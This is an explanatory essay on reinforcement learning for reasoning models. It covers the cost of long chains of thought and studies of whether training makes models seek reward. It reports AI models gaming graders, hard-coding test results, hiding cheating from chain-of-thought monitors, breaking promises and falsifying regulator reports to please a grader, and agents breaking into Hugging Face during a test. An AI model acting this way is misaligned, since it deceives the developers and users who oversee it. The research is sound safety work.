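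Ord agrees that models have to learn to use a long chain of thought and that reinforcement learning teaches this, so his table doesn't show that training contributed little. His concern is that the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for training only once. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that reinforcement learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as 100 times more inference compute. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase in training compute therefore brings half the gain of a tenfold increase in inference compute. He concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require much longer chains of thought.

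Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that cost should be measured against what a person would charge. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long, it is just as economical as before. That is a good objection when agents take on longer and longer tasks, but it doesn't affect the table, because both models answered the same questions.

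The trillion-parameter Ring model allows a partial test on a newer system. In its last stage of training, it learned three effort levels:

| Effort | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 52.5 |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| High | 20,817 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 78.4 |

Length still matters a lot at the lower end. Moving from low to medium effort adds 22 points on both AIME 2026 and HMMT, another school mathematics competition. The next increase in effort uses more than twice as many tokens but adds less than a point on AIME 2026 and about four on HMMT.

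But at low effort, Ring also beats R1's 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024 with much shorter answers, averaging 2,353 tokens. R1 averaged 8,793 on a similar set of competition problems. Ring is a larger model with different pretraining, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning.

A comparison within the Ring project avoids that difficulty. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues collected the model's shortest correct solutions, removed redundant passages and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. Its answers became much shorter, and its score on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2 to 88.1 per cent. Further reinforcement learning, with an update rule that no longer favoured long answers, raised the score to 92.5 per cent.

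Part of the earlier length was wasted. During the first stage, the model's answers kept getting longer even on easy questions it already solved on the first attempt. When Tang and colleagues doubled the smaller model's length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, its answers became nearly twice as long, but its reward hardly improved. Some of the growth in token use since 2024 may therefore be a side effect of how developers trained these models, and later training can reverse it.

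## What the training does to the model's own aims

Ring learned to write long answers to easy questions, which Tang and colleagues did not intend. Reinforcement learning may also change what a model tries to achieve in ways its developers did not plan. Although the training maximises expected reward, the finished model's aim might be to complete the tasks it practised, to do what its users want, to get high scores, or some mixture of these.

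### Reward as a training signal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a system trained on reward will want reward. In a policy-gradient step, the reward only sets how strongly training reinforces the computations behind a rollout. The network never receives the reward as an input and can learn from the step without having any concept of reward.

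Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens computations about those things. The robot would probably become disposed to tidy up. It would come to care about the button only if thoughts about the button guided actions that earned it reward.

*Physics of RL*, an essay that models these dynamics mathematically, gives the extreme example of a policy that memorises a good action for every training situation. Such a policy would get full reward without representing reward, even after an infinitely long training run.

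Reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but it could be common. Policy gradients reinforce any reasoning that leads to high-scoring rollouts, including reasoning about the grader. Pretraining text also discusses graders, tests and reinforcement learning, so a language model will sometimes produce such reasoning before training rewards any of it.

Suppose the model reasons about what the grader checks in a share z of its rollouts. Its success rate is s₁ when it does this and s₀ when it doesn't. Treating these as two kinds of thought, the earlier formula gives a gradient on the log-odds of z, log(z / (1 − z)), of

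z · (1 − z) · (s₁ − s₀)

With z = 0.01, s₁ = 0.6 and s₀ = 0.4, the gradient is 0.002, which is small but positive, so the habit slowly becomes more common. If thinking about the grader doesn't help, training doesn't encourage it, and if it distracts the model from the task, the habit dies out. Turner's robot has z = 0 because it never thinks about the button, so training has nothing to reinforce.

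### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. Either can occur without the other, as Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, shows with an example of each combination:

| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
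|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model writes the expected test results directly into its program because it thinks this will score higher. | A model notices the same trick but avoids it because a grader would probably catch it. |
| **No reward-seeking** | A boat-racing program drives in circles to collect points. | A model solves a programming task as intended without considering its score. |

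The boat comes from a 2016 OpenAI experiment. The program had no concept of a grader, so it could not have been seeking reward in this sense. Language models can hack in the same unthinking way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" and does so out of habit.

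The top right cell is the most troublesome for developers. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects to be caught behaves exactly like an honest one as long as it expects this. Meinke, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such models will misbehave once they predict that graders are absent, imperfect or open to manipulation. He thinks today's models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

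Meinke's main example is an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so he infers that the agents derived it from a more general pursuit of high scores. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which fits his inference. But a single incident can't show how the agents would have behaved if they had held different beliefs about the scoring, so answering that question requires an experiment.

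### Why a grade on the answer leaves the thought unsupervised

In January 2025, Ryan Kidd, co-director of the AI safety research programme MATS, expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to be safer than training on results alone, because it would supervise how a model reached its answer. A developer who grades the reasoning can reject a harmful or dishonest plan even when it leads to a correct answer. Kidd later withdrew the claim.

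The mistake is easy to make, because the training does change the chain of thought. But in the usual set-up the grader looks only at the answer. With z again standing for the thought and y for the answer, the update for one rollout is

R(x, y) · [∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z)]

The reward depends only on the model's final answer, but the gradient update also changes how likely the model is to produce the reasoning that led to it. Suppose a model works out a general solution to a programming task in one rollout, and in another guesses which inputs the tests use and handles only those. If both programs pass, both lines of reasoning get the same reinforcement. If guessing passes more often than solving, training makes guessing more common.

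Grading the answer doesn't keep the chain of thought readable either, as R1-Zero's mixture of Chinese and English showed. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies "language drift", in which chains of thought fill up with unusual or apparently nonsensical language. Koller proves that training on verifiable rewards permits unlimited drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning doesn't, because its training text fixes the words of the thought as well as the answer. In Koller's experiments, drift arose specifically when a model had to learn reasoning that training could not draw out of the base model.

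Koller also proves that developers can't limit drift without limiting the expected reward, because restricting a model's thoughts rules out some policies, and the best remaining policy can't be better than the best overall. The result suggests that performance and readability conflict in the most advanced models. It doesn't show how large the loss is, though, and DeepSeek reported only a slight drop in performance from the language reward it used for R1.

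Developers could instead grade the thoughts themselves, as Kidd had assumed they would. This has its own danger, because it gives the model a reason to produce thoughts that look good. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in 2025 for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it. ("Reason" here is shorthand: the penalty makes the revealing text less likely, but it doesn't necessarily affect the cheating.)

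Reading chains of thought is therefore an unreliable way to learn what a model is pursuing. Højmark and colleagues point to two cases in which Anthropic examined its models' internals instead. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, sometimes when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. These findings show that the models keep track of graders, but not whether a model would side with the grader against its developers.

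### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, directly tests whether models seek reward. The team changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured the effect on their behaviour, because a reward-seeker's behaviour should depend on those beliefs.

The simplest method would be to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, and this can work. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But capable models are often suspicious of such statements. In one transcript, a model treated the grader's preference as a trap and did what OpenAI's leadership wanted. In another, a model decided to side with users because it thought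 graders would reward that.

The team therefore taught each belief through fine-tuning, with a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos, papers and discussions set in a world where the grader rewards one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite style. The other authority is either the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.
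2. The team fine-tunes one copy of the model under test on these documents, with the ordinary next-token loss. It fine-tunes a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the team counts how often each uses the style.

If f is the style, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority doesn't − rate of f when the preferences are swapped

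A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better. Each set had about 4,600 documents (10 million tokens) per authority, for a total of 20 million tokens per copy. The documents covered only what the authorities preferred, not how AI models behaved, because the model could have imitated any behaviour they described.

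The second authority is necessary because, in the team's early experiments, models that learned one authority's preference often assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes might infer that users like it too, and follow the grader's preference in order to help them. When the documents also describe users as having the opposite preference, a wish to help users no longer explains why a model follows the grader.

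To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. The team also tested two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained independently. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for the one based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood considered a weaker example of a reward hacker. Learning to hack thus made at least one model more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences, even those unrelated to cheating.

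### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiment used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed only to improve its capabilities, without any safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another, so the late checkpoints were not just more responsive to documents or to authority in general.

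In a second experiment, the documents were about honesty instead of coding style. In one version, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so, with the gap also given as a difference in log-odds:

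| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Log-odds make gaps easier to compare when some rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent and can't move much further. Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by almost 70 for the late checkpoint and by about 2 for the earlier one.

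The late checkpoint mostly sided with the grader in both conditions. It broke its promise 87 per cent of the time although the leadership wanted honesty, and kept it 91 per cent of the time although the leadership wanted the task done. The 9 per cent rate of broken promises in the second condition is therefore not evidence that the model was honest. In its chain of thought, the model often stated its choice explicitly, and sometimes acknowledged the conflict before siding with the grader. In a second test, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator. The gap between conditions was again small for the earlier checkpoint and large for the late one.

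The rates before fine-tuning complicate the comparison somewhat. The late checkpoint already broke its promises about 87 per cent of the time, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour, and almost all the change came from the other set. On the earlier checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate well below where it had started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents drew attention to honesty, whichever behaviour the grader favoured. The gap between the two copies is therefore a better measure than either rate alone, because any effect the two sets share cancels out.

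The experiment also has limits that affect how far its results apply:

- OpenAI did not release these checkpoints. The version of o3 that people used had further training, and the experiment did not measure how much of the tendency was left.
- The results are about programming and closely related agent tasks, where graders are often easy to notice. The same model might pay much less attention to graders in ordinary conversation.
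- The upward trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and on some tasks the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them.
- The team matched the two authorities' documents for length, tone and variety, but could not rule out other differences that made one authority more persuasive.

The method also can't show why a model follows the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being changed by training so that it can pursue something else later. Both would produce the same gap. The difference could matter a lot, because the second kind of model has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect it. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, people who first saw o3's reasoning from the end of this kind of training often found it less worrying because the model seemed to care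 only about its reward on the current task. The commenter is confident that later training doesn't remove all of this reasoning, but considers it an open question how much is removed and how much is merely hidden.

### An attempt with Olmo 3

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on o3 because its weights are not public. In December 2026, a participant in a training course tried it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate. vigji has published the code, the documents and every output.

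The two models differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | o3 checkpoints | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Undisclosed | 7 or 32 billion parameters |
| Training data | Undisclosed | Public |
| Comparison | Early and late in one reinforcement learning run | Before and after reinforcement learning |
| Result | Growing preference for the grader | No such effect |

The sizes and data come from *Model Card for Olmo 3.1 7B RL-Zero Math*, which describes a related Olmo model built for research by Ai2, a non-profit institute. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size or how much reinforcement learning the run used, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much the two models differ. But o3 was a leading company's flagship reasoning model, and a larger model with longer training has more opportunity to learn what graders tend to reward. It may also have a clearer idea of what a grader is. The method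 depends on the model having such an idea, because documents about "the grader" can't reveal a preference for something the model doesn't represent.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, while learning to hack its rewards, also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to the original tasks. This misalignment happened more in runs where the model reasoned about the hack. So reinforcement learning can have broad side effects on a small model when hacking is rewarded. Olmo's ordinary training may have offered less reward for thinking about the grader than o3's did.

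The null result is good evidence that training on verifiable rewards doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker, but it provides little evidence about the largest models. The o3 result comes from one training run at one company, so researchers can't tell from the two experiments which difference between them matters. To find out, they would have to change the amount or variety of reinforcement learning while keeping the model the same.

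### Why varied tasks may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* gives a reason to expect variety to matter. It divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about the grader and those in which it relies on "local" skills, which are ways of succeeding at one kind of task without thinking about reward. The model can improve at both, and improves faster at whichever it uses more. Both kinds of skill, and the tendency to think about the grader, can carry over to other tasks to some extent.

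When a model trains on a single kind of task, reward-seeking can win out over a task-specific skill in two ways. It may work better from the start and become common before the skill catches up, or it may start out no better but improve faster. When training covers many kinds of task, the outcome depends mainly on what carries over between them. The thought "the grader probably checks edge cases" is useful on thousands of programming tasks, whereas a trick for parsing dates helps with only a few.

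A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose reasoning about the grader raises the success rate by 20 points on every kind of task, and the habit carries over completely from one kind to another. Each kind of task then pushes the habit's log-odds up by z(1 − z) × 0.2 per training step, and the pushes add up. The table gives the number of steps until the habit appears in half of all rollouts:

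| Initial share of rollouts | 1 kind of task | 10 kinds | 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 541 | 54 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 5,064 | 506 | 51 |
| 0.01% | 50,087 | 5,009 | 501 |

Meanwhile, the model is learning a local skill for each kind of task. Suppose that none of these skills carries over to other kinds of task, and that each closes the 20-point gap after 1,000 steps. Training then no longer favours thinking about the grader, so reward-seeking takes over only where the table shows fewer than 1,000 steps. If the habit starts in 1 per cent of rollouts, one kind of task is enough. At 0.1 per cent it takes at least six kinds, and at 0.01 per cent at least 51.

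In this example, adding kinds of task also increases the total training, but the result is the same if the total is fixed. If ten kinds of task share the same compute, reward-seeking that starts at 0.1 per cent of rollouts still takes 5,064 steps to reach half of them. Each local skill gets a tenth of the practice and needs 10,000 steps to catch up, so reward-seeking becomes common first.

The fuller model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to dominate. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The pattern also held in simulations where tasks varied in difficulty and in how similar they were to one another, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over between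 tasks at least as well as the local skills.

These are strong assumptions. The essay itself calls it unrealistic to assume that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help the model when it does think about the grader. Several replies to the essay raise further problems. If a model still needs skill at the task itself to score well, reasoning about the grader may be extra work with little benefit. Arithmetic also carries over well to other tasks without being reward-seeking, so varied training should strengthen any strategy that works widely, including many that developers want.

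Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) extends this approach beyond the toy model. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be anything that some rollouts have and others lack, such as a lie or a thought about the grader. The formula z(1 − z)(s₁ − s₀) is the simplest case of such a pressure, with one trait, one kind of task and fixed success rates.

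The purpose is to replace general arguments about what training "should" favour with measurements that researchers can compare. If reward-seeking increases during a run, a developer would want to know whether this happened because reward-seeking succeeds more often on certain tasks or because the effects of training on other tasks carried over. The first problem requires better graders on those tasks, while the second may require a different mix of tasks.

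Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework empirically across different training pipelines and models. Similar measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking. The answer matters because the largest runs now use about a million environments, as Lambert reports. The hypothesis would also fit the difference between o3 and Olmo 3 if o3's training was more varied. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed o3's training tasks, and the two models differ in too many ways for a clean test.

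### Rewarding honesty and other good traits

If training can spread a general tendency to please graders, it may also be able to spread general tendencies that developers want. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026). Its researchers wrote realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education, and rewarded responses for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and openness to correction. They mixed a small amount of this data into a broader reinforcement learning run.

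The resulting model did better on most of the 50-plus evaluations than a model that had the same amount of training without the extra data. The evaluations covered reward hacking, deception, harmful advice, mental health and other subjects, and many used tasks and graders unlike those in training. Seemingly unrelated behaviour improved even when all the training situations came from one field. The trained models were also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with hostile prompts.

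OpenAI did not disclose its environments or training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 51,200 rollouts. This small run reproduced the main findings: the traits improved in fields outside the training data, scores rose on alignment benchmarks, and the model became more resistant to prompts that gave it a harmful persona.

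The results were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling 2 Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. If so, better data might restore the effect. Otherwise, the method may work better on some models than on others.

Even where the scores improve, it is unclear whether the model has become more truthful or has learned that graders reward truthfulness. Either would raise its scores on evaluations where it suspects a grader is present. The o3 experiment shows that the second effect can be large, since the late checkpoint broke only 9 per cent of its promises after it learned that its grader valued honesty. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against deceptive behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the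 model was more aware of its graders.

The improvements on unfamiliar tasks and the resistance to hostile prompts make it unlikely that the model learned only a narrow trick. They don't rule out reward-seeking, because a belief about what graders like can carry over to new tasks as widely as an honest disposition. Researchers could use contrastive documents to help distinguish the two, teaching one copy of the trained model that graders now reward lying and another that they reward honesty. If both copies told the truth about equally often, the training would have changed more than the model's beliefs about its grader.
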